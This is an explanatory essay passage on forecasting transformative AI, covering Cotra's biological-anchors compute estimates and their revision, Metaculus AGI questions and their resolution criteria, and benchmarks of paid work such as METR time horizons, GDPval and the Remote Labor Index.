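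A remote bookkeeper has to write clear emails, but she also has to learn a new client's invoicing software, trace missing payments through spreadsheets and remember what the client agreed to months earlier. The Direct Approach tests only whether a model's text looks human, so a model could pass without showing that it can do the rest of her job.

Cotra put most emphasis on learning. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model in 2020, had trained on as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years, yet it was less useful than a person in nearly every job that consists of language. She concluded that a transformative model would probably need to learn new skills about as efficiently as a human does.

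Cotra expected models well below this bar to do plenty of useful work. For example, a developer could automate customer service calls by training a language model on general text, then on transcripts of real calls, and then on customers' ratings. She thought such models could take over or greatly speed up more than 5% of paid work. But a model that handles calls well can't go on to learn chemistry if the company needs a chemist.

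The target doesn't require physical work, though Cotra listed some factory tasks, such as painting and tying knots, among those that AI might automate early. Epoch AI points out that robotics has lagged behind, so AI might take over much of the world's knowledge work before it takes over physical jobs.

That makes the tenfold growth harder to explain, because a construction firm with free office work still needs bricklayers. Cotra's main explanation was that automating science would give the world far more scientists, who would develop better technology, which would speed up science again. So she argued for the sufficiency claim, which Barnett and Besiroglu had left aside. But her argument isn't part of the calculation, which gives a date for the model but not for the growth.

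### The compute requirement

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Karnofsky described the method as two questions: how much would it cost to train a model as big as a human brain to do the hardest tasks humans do, and when will that be cheap enough for someone to do it?

Cotra assumed that the model would need about 10^16 operations for each second of thinking at human speed, ten times her estimate for the brain. Going by the ratio of computation to size in existing neural networks, such a model would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The formula for training it is:

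Training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations per second of thinking, and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of training examples, which grows with the size of the model. In a worked example, Cotra used K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, so a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters needs about 6.5 × 10^14 examples.

H is the effective horizon length, roughly how many seconds of experience the model needs before it gets feedback on how well it did. A language model gets feedback on every token, so its horizon is about one second. If a model had to finish a novel before getting any feedback, its horizon might be a year or more. Because H multiplies everything else in the formula, a horizon a thousand times longer requires a thousand times the compute.

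Cotra didn't know which horizon would apply, so she divided the possibilities into three ranges. She added three other ways of estimating the requirement from biology and gave each of the six a probability.

| Hypothesis | Basis for the estimate | Median requirement (FLOP) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback within 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
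| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback within 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback within about 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% is for the possibility that even the evolution estimate is too low.

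Cotra took long horizons seriously because evolution may have required them. If natural selection favoured animals that learned quickly, it could do so only through how they fared over lifetimes of months or years. Training a model to learn quickly might likewise require letting it spend months on a new skill before scoring the result.

But developers may not have to wait that long. Human raters could reward a model's individual steps, just as parents praise a child for brushing her teeth long before anyone can see the effect. Skills learned on short tasks might also carry over to long ones. OpenAI trained its program for the video game Dota with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty minutes. The program beat human players largely through fast combat, and its strategy was only mediocre.

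Most real jobs mix skills with short and long horizons, and the compute estimate depends heavily on the mixture. In one of Cotra's simple models, a fixed share of the training data goes to the skills with the shortest horizons, the same share of what remains goes to skills with horizons ten times longer, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%, which makes about a 150,000-fold difference in compute. No one had measured the share.

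### From 2052 to 2040

To get a date, Cotra compared the requirement with the compute a developer could afford each year, allowing for bigger budgets, cheaper chips and better algorithms. Her median was about 2052. She assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if the requirement exceeded even the evolution estimate.

Two years later her personal median was about 2040, and her probability of transformative AI by 2036 had risen from 15% to 35%. Zach Stein-Perlman announced the change in a post called *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022). The event she was forecasting had also changed, so the ten-year difference in the title doesn't measure how much sooner she expected a single event.

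Cotra listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the first was a lower bar for transformative AI. She now thought automating most machine-learning research and engineering would be enough, provided this made AI progress many times faster. Suppose human researchers are ten years away from building an AI scientist. If AI systems that do this research make the field ten times faster, the AI scientist is only one year away, so those systems change the world almost as soon as the AI scientist would.

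Automating one field should take a smaller model than automating all of them. Cotra also expected machine-learning research to need shorter horizons, because most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in its code, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation behind it. She also no longer thought that the first transformative models would have to learn new skills efficiently, which had been her main reason for expecting long horizons.

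The 2020 target differed from text prediction mainly in requiring long plans and learning on the job. The 2022 update relaxed both requirements, so the new target was much closer to a language model. Cotra also added a hypothesis in which training takes about as much compute as scaling up a GPT model to roughly the size of a brain.

Some of the inputs changed as well. Cotra found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much compute in 2020 as she had assumed. She also gave weight to the possibility that profitable AI products would speed up research by attracting more investment. Progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters predicted. These changes would have brought the date forward even with the old target, so the move to 2040 doesn't show how much sooner she expected a general remote worker.

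Cotra did, however, count one finding as a reason for later dates. Hoffmann and colleagues had shown that training data should grow in proportion to a model's size, faster than in Cotra's formula. At their 20 tokens per parameter, her brain-sized model would need about nine times as many examples. A commenter objected that the old training method still worked, so a better one could only bring AI closer. That is clearly right if the target is a given level of performance. Cotra's conclusion follows only if the model has to be a certain size. This exposes a weakness in anchoring the forecast to the brain, because a remote worker's employer has no reason to care about the model's size.

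### Why the 2052 date now looks late

Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, blames the late date mostly on the assumed pace of algorithmic progress. He draws on John Crox's 2025 review of Tom Davidson's version of the model, which also allows for AI speeding up AI research. Crox compared the assumptions with newer figures from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra compute, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI's figure was 10.7-fold.

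That 10.7 is the product of 3.6 for physical compute and 3.0 for algorithms, whereas the 3.6 that Cotra and Davidson assumed was for both together. They were close on spending and the price of compute, though they ignored the trend towards longer training runs. But they expected better algorithms to multiply compute by only about 1.3 a year, which accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap on a log scale.

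Cotra acknowledged that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The amount fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can work directly on a benchmark but not on a model that nobody has built. Even 1.7-fold a year would have been far too low. Alexander's explanation is that researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for tasks like AlexNet's, while frontier AI had much more room to improve.

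When Crox reran Davidson's model with the new figures, the median moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander takes this as evidence that the method was sound and that one wrong parameter estimate spoiled the result. This seems fair for the arithmetic, but the rerun is weaker evidence about the target, since no remote-work program of the kind Cotra described existed for him to check the compute requirement against.

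Her reason for assuming slower progress may also be partly right. Epoch AI's figure of 3.0 describes progress on existing models. If efficiency at writing code tripled every year but efficiency at learning an unfamiliar job improved more slowly, effective compute for a remote worker would grow by less than 10.7 times a year.

### Growth rate against definition

Alexander describes AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten) away. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train, so an increase of that size gives 10^35 FLOP, a little above Cotra's medium-horizon estimate. Each factor of ten takes 1.8 years if growth is 3.6 times a year, and just under one year if it is 10.7 times.

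| Requirement (FLOP) | Factors of ten above GPT-3 | Years at 3.6 times a year | Years at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^31 (short horizon) | 8 | 14 | 8 |
| 10^35 (Alexander's distance) | 12 | 22 | 12 |
| 10^38 (long horizon) | 15 | 27 | 15 |
| 10^41 (evolution) | 18 | 32 | 17 |

Counting from 2020, the faster rate moves the date for reaching 10^35 from about 2042 to about 2032. Both dates assume constant growth, which is a simplification. Reaching 10^35 by 2052 would require average growth of only about 2.4 times a year, and Cotra expected spending to grow more slowly once training runs became very expensive.

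Making the target ten times harder adds 1.8 years at the slower rate and one year at the faster rate. At the slower rate, the target would have to be about 370,000 times harder to cause a ten-year delay. In a model like this, requiring AGI to also negotiate a contract or run a budget moves the date by only a year or two, while an error in the growth rate moves it by a decade.

Alexander goes further and says that the choice among Cotra's horizons hardly matters over such a distance. He is right that removing the extreme estimates barely changes her average, because the high and low ones cancel out. But the short-horizon and long-horizon estimates differ by a factor of ten million, which takes nearly thirteen years to cover at the slower rate and seven at the faster. Someone confident in one of them would get a quite different date.

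He also argues that the short horizon is already ruled out, since AI systems have completed tasks in METR's tests that take people hours. He seems to confuse two kinds of horizon. METR measures how long a task the finished model can do, while Cotra's H is about how often the model gets feedback in training. Under the short-horizon hypothesis, a model could train on short pieces of work and then do long ones, so success at long tasks isn't evidence against it.

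The growth rate matters most only when more compute is enough to reach the target. Cotra allowed for one exception within AI research, that current training methods might never produce a transformative model, however large the training run. Physical work and adoption raise a similar problem, because a training run ten times larger doesn't supply electricians or get planning approval for a factory.

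Suppose the target is tenfold economic growth, and the world needs fifteen years to build the necessary robots and power stations once the model exists. If the model takes 10^35 FLOP, the growth arrives in about 2057 at the slower rate and 2047 at the faster rate. Choosing the economic effect as the target instead of the model therefore delays the date by fifteen years, which more than offsets the ten years gained by correcting to the faster rate.

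## Metaculus: one question about screen tasks and one that adds a robot

People could argue for years about whether a program like Cotra's remote worker had arrived. Metaculus, the public forecasting site behind the 2032 date in Growiec and Prettner's list, tries to prevent such arguments by publishing resolution criteria, the written conditions for deciding whether a forecast event has happened. It has two long-running questions about general AI: the weak question, about a "weakly general" system that only has to do things on a screen, and the general question, about the first "general" system, which also has to build a model car.

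### The criteria

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set four tests that a typical college graduate could easily pass. An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, called any system that passed them "an artificial general intelligence", so the word "weakly" was added later. Metaculus' other question, about general AI, also has four tests, but Manifold's mirror of it describes them only as tests that "at least some humans" could complete.

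| | Weak question | General question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to catch the machine out |
| Language and knowledge | 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | 90% on average in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and at least 75% in each |
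| Exam or programming | 75th percentile in SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, at the first attempt |
| Action | All 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, after less than 100 hours of play | Assembly of a 1:8 scale model Ferrari from written instructions |

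Both questions require a single system to pass every test. For the weak question, the system must also be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress in the video game, so a developer can't simply combine four specialist programs. But a developer could still train one language model specially on SAT problems, pronoun puzzles and *Montezuma's Revenge*, and it would count as unified without being any better at anything else.

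Either a public demonstration or a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system can pass would settle the weak question. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing vote. The official date is the day a public description of the system first appeared, even if the vote comes much later.

### The medians

| Date of forecast | Weak question | General question | Gap |
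|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 | 5 years 3 months |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 4 years 2 months |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

The two August medians were recorded about three weeks apart, which hardly affects the gap between them. The latest pair is from 26 October 2026. Growiec and Prettner took their 2032 date from the general question in April, and the crowd's forecast has since moved almost two years from it.

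Sarma and colleagues describe a long fall in the crowd's dates since 2020, and stress that it holds even where the criteria include robotics. But some of that fall may come from changes to the criteria. The general question opened in August 2020, and its criteria now include the APPS programming exercises, which came out in 2021, so the people who forecast in 2020 can't have been answering the present version.

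### Why the gap is not the price of a robot

The model car is the only physical task in either question, but every other test differs too. The general question has a much harder conversation test, and it replaces pronoun puzzles and school mathematics with a broad exam and programming. The gap between the two forecasts therefore doesn't isolate the extra time AI needs to learn physical work.

Metaculus has a separate question about a long, adversarial Turing test with well-informed judges. Its median was May 2029 in a reading that seems to date from late 2025 or early 2026. That is more than a year and a half later than the weak question's median as it stood in October 2025, so the harder Turing test may explain a good part of the gap between the weak and general questions. The comparison is rough, because only 175 people had answered and the test isn't exactly the one in the general question.

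A system could also pass the general question's tests without passing the weak question's. Suppose a company demonstrates a system in 2029 that holds the conversation, passes the exams and builds the Ferrari, but nobody tests it on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The general question would resolve, while the weak one might stay open. In that case the gap would be negative, so it couldn't measure the time needed to build a robot.

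Metaculus's superintelligence forecast makes the gap even stranger. In October 2026, forecasters expected the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after weak AGI. Adding that to the weak question's median gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the first "general" system. The same calculation with forecasts from a year earlier put superintelligence almost three years before general AI. Adding medians gives only a rough date, and far fewer people answered the superintelligence question. Still, either forecasters think a superintelligence could exist for months before anyone asks it to build a model car, or the separate forecasts are inconsistent.

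### How the weak question moved later while models improved

Between August 2025 and July 2026 the weak question's median moved sixteen months later, from April 2027 to August 2028. The whole delay could have happened without any forecaster losing confidence in the models. In August 2025 the Metaculus forecast gave a 25% chance to dates before 9 January 2026. Once that day had passed without anyone announcing a qualifying system, forecasters had to move that 25% to later dates. The new median then falls where the old forecast reached 62.5%, between the old median and the upper quartile of June 2030. If probability is spread evenly between those two dates, the new median is about November 2028, three months later than the actual one.

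The Metaculus median had slipped before. When the prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened, the median was 18 October 2025. Twelve days after that date, the median was 17 October 2027.

Better models bring the event closer only if someone runs the tests on them, and there is little sign that anyone is doing so. In a February 2026 post, relayed in Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the management professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four tests as passed. He credited GPT-4.5 with the conversation, GPT-3 with the pronoun puzzles and GPT-4 with the mathematics, which left only the Atari game. But the question requires a single model to pass all four.

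The conversation result is also open to dispute. Participants picked GPT-4.5, prompted to act human, as the real person 73% of the time, but the conversations lasted only five minutes. It is a matter of opinion whether that is "of the type" that would win the silver medal, and the contest can't be used to settle it because it last ran in 2019. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) drew five forecasters and closed as "Ambiguous" after about a month. The site also asked directly about this test in *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, which closed at 60% with 791 forecasters. Metaculus then listed it as awaiting resolution.

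A post from May 2023, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, argues that the conversation is the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent. The judge can easily expose a commercial chatbot by asking how to make a chemical weapon, because a stiff lecture about policy will give it away. Making the model more capable doesn't help with this. Someone would have to build a version that doesn't talk like a chatbot, and a company that sells assistants has little reason to do so.

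The limit on SAT exams in the training data is another problem, because leading developers train on enormous collections of text and rarely say what is in them. A model may well have seen more than ten exams, in which case a perfect score wouldn't count. Outsiders have no way to check this, so they have to rely on what the developer tells them.

Commenters mention the Atari game most often. One trader in the prediction market bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025 because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the single-system rule. In *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a tester tried OpenAI's computer-using agent on games and found that it struggled with spatial relationships and contrasting colours. The tester thought the question had been "resolved in spirit" since 2020, when GPT-3 showed surprising range in language and another program, Agent57, did the same in Atari games. That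 seems too generous, since neither program could do the other's work and the rule requires a single system to do both.

The game itself probably isn't the obstacle. The weak question's criteria link to an older question, Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?* (2017). Forecasting on it closed in 2018, with a last estimate of June 2019. A much stricter question, Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), allows under 30 minutes of learning instead of 100 hours. In November 2025 its median was April 2026, about eighteen months earlier than the weak question's median at the time. Only 62 people had forecast, so this is thin evidence, but it suggests that the delay lies in getting a general system to play the game, or in getting anyone to try.

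By October 2026, uncertainty about testing had moved the lower quartile for the weak question into the past, to 23 September, a month earlier. Forecasters were therefore putting a quarter of the probability on a qualifying system having already been public for weeks. The backdating rule allows this, though some of that probability may come from forecasts that people had forgotten to update. Either way, forecasters were partly guessing about something that a few days of testing might have settled.

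### What the forecasters are forecasting

Some critics suspect that many users forecast their own idea of AGI and ignore the criteria. The "key factors" that Metaculus lets users propose and vote on give this some support. In October 2025, no factor listed on Anthony's question mentioned any of the four tests. The most popular was a Chinese war over Taiwan, with 27 votes. A joke about an AI enrolling at an art school in Vienna had 22, and power-grid delays and export controls had none.

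The sudden fall in both medians between July and October 2026 supports the same conclusion. The weak question's median moved about a year earlier and the general question's nearly two years earlier, even though the general question includes the robot. During those months OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Forecasters may have reasoned that better models would speed up robotics, but they may also have reacted to the word "AGI".

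If forecasters did follow the criteria, their dates would still be a poor guide to transformative AI. The tests are all short, so a system could pass every one and still be unable to run a project for a month. Longterm Wiki similarly warns that such a system might not be able to replace human workers. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* asks whether the system that resolves the general question will be one its author wouldn't call AGI. Only seven traders took part, and they put the chance at 76%. The general question could also resolve too late, because a system that did all the world's office work wouldn't resolve it until it could also put together a model car. Even the arrival of something called AGI needn't mean a new industrial revolution to these forecasters, whose median for world economic growth five years afterwards is about 7.4% a year.

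### The case for fixed criteria

People can make these complaints because Metaculus wrote down its criteria. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?") (Lee, 2026) discusses a forecast that has no written criteria. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, makes nine predictions for the following twelve months, and the last is just "AGI 2027". The report also grades its past predictions. It counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, and it requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them. But "AGI 2027" has no conditions, and Lee asks what anyone could grade it against a year later.

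Letting experts decide is a possible compromise, but then people argue about which experts to choose. The market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 took its event from Metaculus but also required "industry experts" to agree that it had happened. One commenter refused to bet on those terms, saying that people in the industry are biased.

Lee's point seems right as far as it goes. Someone who thinks the Atari game is a silly test can propose a better one and compare forecasts for the two. Nobody can do that with an undefined term, and a forecaster who never has to specify the event can avoid ever being proved wrong. But a written test is only useful if someone runs it. A typed-conversation contest and a few hundred hours of an old video game would cost almost nothing compared with training a leading model, and until someone pays for them, the weak question's date will depend partly on whether anyone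 runs the tests.

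## Tests of paid work: time horizons, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Metaculus' weak question depends on a single pass-or-fail result and on someone running the tests. Three newer measures give each model a score on tasks that resemble paid work. METR's time horizon is the length of software task that a model can complete. GDPval, from OpenAI, compares a model's work on single assignments with a professional's. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, counts the freelance projects that a model completes well enough for a client to accept. These measures can give very different results. In late 2025, one model matched or beat professionals on most GDPval assignments but failed 39 out of every 40 projects in the Remote Labor Index.

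### METR's time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It measures how hard a task the model can do. The model usually finishes much faster than the person would.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) started with 170 tasks. The shortest 66 are tasks that take a person between one and thirty seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 are software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours. One of these takes just under an hour and requires the agent to work out from examples how to convert files to another format, then write a script that does it. The last seven are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. A program scores every task.

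METR timed paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, as they attempted the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, although for 21 tasks METR had to use its researchers' estimates. On the two longer groups of tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, so a model's 50% success rate is better than it sounds, at least compared with people who are new to the project.

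Each model attempts each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fit a curve to the results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns the result into a probability, which is 50% when t equals h.

The 80% horizon is the point on the same curve where the odds of success are four to one. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, because the curve is shallow. If the factor is five, β is about 0.86 with natural logarithms, the 95% horizon is about 30 times shorter than the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 200 times shorter. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. On this curve, its horizon would be 22 minutes at 80%, under four minutes at 95% and about half a minute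 at 99%. The 95% and 99% figures follow only from the curve's shape, because METR has too few tasks to measure such high success rates directly.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simple explanation for the decline, that an agent is equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task. In that case the 80% horizon would be about a third as long as the 50% horizon. METR found a wider gap, probably because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks were in the first group could rely on the model for those.

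The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025, doubling about every 207 days. GPT-5 reached about 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. On the new tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and an early version of its Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. Kwa and colleagues trust the growth rate more than any single estimate, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's horizon.

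When METR added Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of current results, in May, it also posted a notice there that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and it has few tasks much longer than 16 hours. The estimate is also sensitive to errors because success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. Near a 50% success rate, a ten-point difference corresponds to a 60% difference in horizon, so a few faulty tasks could change an estimate from 16 hours to 26. Adding longer tasks is expensive because METR would have to pay several professionals for several days' work on each one.

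*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical critique from 2026, reanalyses METR's data on 228 tasks and calls the whole success curve a more complete summary than the 50% point. That seems right for anyone deciding whether to delegate work, because two models could have the same 16-hour horizon while one was far more reliable on one-hour tasks.

A 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do two days of an employee's work, because METR's tasks come with complete instructions and the people it times don't know the project. In a small experiment on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained it. The agents' success rates matched what their time horizons would predict from the contractors' times. By that comparison, a two-hour horizon corresponds to work that takes a maintainer about 7 to 24 minutes.

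The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. Horizons grew exponentially there too, but from very different levels, and METR expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Kwa and colleagues also found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those without clear feedback, but improved on them about as quickly as on less messy ones.

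### GDPval

To build GDPval, OpenAI chose 44 occupations, including film editors, compliance officers and real estate brokers, from the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then created assignments from their own work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). Each assignment consists of a request, some background and the reference files needed for the job (Arora, 2025, *GDPVAL*). OpenAI has published 220 of the 1,320 assignments.

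Expert graders compare the model's work with a professional's finished work without knowing which is which. The model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties. Counting ties makes parity look easier to reach than it is. A model exactly as good as the professionals would score 60% if a fifth of comparisons ended in ties.

OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 13.7% on GDPval, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. Patwardhan and colleagues described the best models of autumn 2025 as approaching the experts' quality. GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% that December, and updated results put the top model at roughly 74%. The launch tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* list several other tests of professional work but no GDPval score. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, still runs GDPval tasks. It found that Astra needed 24 turns per task, compared with 60 for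 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, though this doesn't show that Astra's work is better.

In GDPval, someone has already decided what needs doing, found the right files and written clear instructions, so a score of 70.9% doesn't mean that a model can do 70.9% of a job. A paralegal, for example, may spend longer finding out which version of a contract the client signed than summarising it. OpenAI accepts that the test is limited and plans versions that cover more industries and interactive work. Its chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, concluded only that people in these jobs could hand some of their work to a model.

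The score also doesn't measure how bad the losing work is. An accountant who invented figures in three reports out of ten would lose her job, even if the other seven were better than a colleague's.

### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested whether AI agents could complete whole projects that freelancers had already done. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, they collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork and kept the 240 that were complete and of professional quality. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The index excludes physical work and projects that require talking to the client or whose results take a long time to judge.

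Three evaluators each judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The "automation rate" is the share of projects where a majority of the evaluators say yes.

At launch the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of projects, or six out of 240. By June 2026 the leader was Claude Opus 4.6, which completed 4.17%, or ten. A difference of four projects could easily be due to chance. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported that month that Scale AI's Udari Madhushani Sehwag didn't expect agents to improve quickly. She said they could do parts of a project but couldn't reliably finish a whole one (*AI Agent表現不如預期 新研究揭不到5%任務能獨力完成*, "AI agents fall short of expectations", 2026).

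The scores then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that GPT-5.5 completed 6.3% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8%. In November 2026, Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The November figures come from Anthropic's own comparisons, which is a reason for some caution about Fable 5.2's lead.

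Part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from larger budgets and better tools. The first agents could spend $30 per project. The newer ones could spend $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5, and had a virtual desktop with over 30 professional applications. They also had a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both had this newer setup, so the gap between their scores is better evidence of a difference between models than the overall rise is.

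Hinchcliffe notes that the top score has doubled about every three months but warns against extending the trend. The score can double only once more, since doubling 41.3% twice would take it past 100%.

Unfinished work, which Sehwag emphasizes, explains only some of the early failures. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of failed projects and incomplete work in 35.7%, and some projects had both problems. The newer agents' work looks much better at first sight. Fable 5 redesigned a client's engagement ring and produced a convincing picture of it, but the prongs holding the stone were too crude for a jeweller to accept.

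### Why one model can score 70.9% and 2.5%

GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on GDPval, but its best score on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5%. Much of the gap arises because a model must get more right to pass a Remote Labor Index project. A GDPval assignment is one piece of work, and the model can win on it even if it loses badly on the next. A freelance project may need a floor plan, a 3D model and a set of pictures that all show the same bathroom. If a project had ten independent parts, and the model did each acceptably 70% of the time, it would complete the whole project less than 3% of the time. Real projects don't divide so neatly, but the example shows that the two scores needn't contradict each other.

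The tests also differ in the types of files they require. METR's tasks are mostly code, and many GDPval assignments end in a document or spreadsheet, while the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects often call for video, audio or 3D models. Early successes on the index included writing reports and retrieving data, as well as making logos and sound effects. A text-based AGI that couldn't see or draw would fail many of the projects, so a low score isn't evidence that text-based AGI hasn't arrived. The index is a better test of Cotra's remote worker, who must be able to use the same software as everyone else.

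Because of this mixture of skills, the projects also lack the link between length and difficulty that METR's method needs. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they took the freelancer and found that models did no worse on the long ones, and perhaps slightly better. The models failed to transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly, but finished in minutes some coding and digital art that takes people hours. A time horizon can therefore summarize progress in software well but be almost useless for predicting when AI will be able to do remote work in general.

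GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, the two tests built from professionals' past work, don't require a model to find much missing context. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both for Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and concluded that the tasks are too self-contained for even high scores to show that AI could automate whole digital professions.

Epoch AI then tested models on its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and the models had to gather the context themselves. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), but a report can earn two thirds of the marks and still be unpublishable. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including these two successors, and none met the standard Epoch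 AI expects of an employee.

OpenAI's internal figures suggest a similar gap in software. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) ("OpenAI's AI agents already complete 46% of short research tasks on their own") reports that the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The 50% horizon on this work is therefore no more than a few hours, although METR had estimated at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview half a year earlier. The models differ, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate. Success rates also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

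### Twenty steps at 95%

Suppose a job has 20 steps, an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and a single uncorrected error ruins the result. The chance of finishing the job correctly is 0.95^20, or about 36%. To reach 80%, the agent would have to get each step right about 98.9% of the time.

Checking helps a lot. The table describes a hypothetical agent that checks each step, retries it once if it finds an error, and never mistakes correct work for an error.

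| Chance of getting a step right | Job succeeds without checking | Checks catch half of errors | Checks catch every error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 32% | 82% |
| 95% | 36% | 59% | 95% |
| 98% | 67% | 81% | 99% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 99.8% |

The first two columns also show how steady progress can produce a sudden jump in the automation rate. Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 95% triples the number of finished jobs. Scale AI found that newer models were steadily beating older ones in direct comparisons of their work while the automation rate was still close to zero.

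In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) analyzed over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's work on text-based job tasks and found mostly gradual progress. They saw little sign that abilities jump abruptly in narrow groups of tasks, which was the existing view. If they are right, there may be no particular moment when text-based AGI arrives, and its date will depend on the threshold chosen.

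Retrying helps only if errors are partly due to chance. An agent that can't read a scanned plan will still misread it on the fifth attempt. GPT-5 failed some of METR's tasks every time and others only sometimes, which suggests that both kinds of failure are common.

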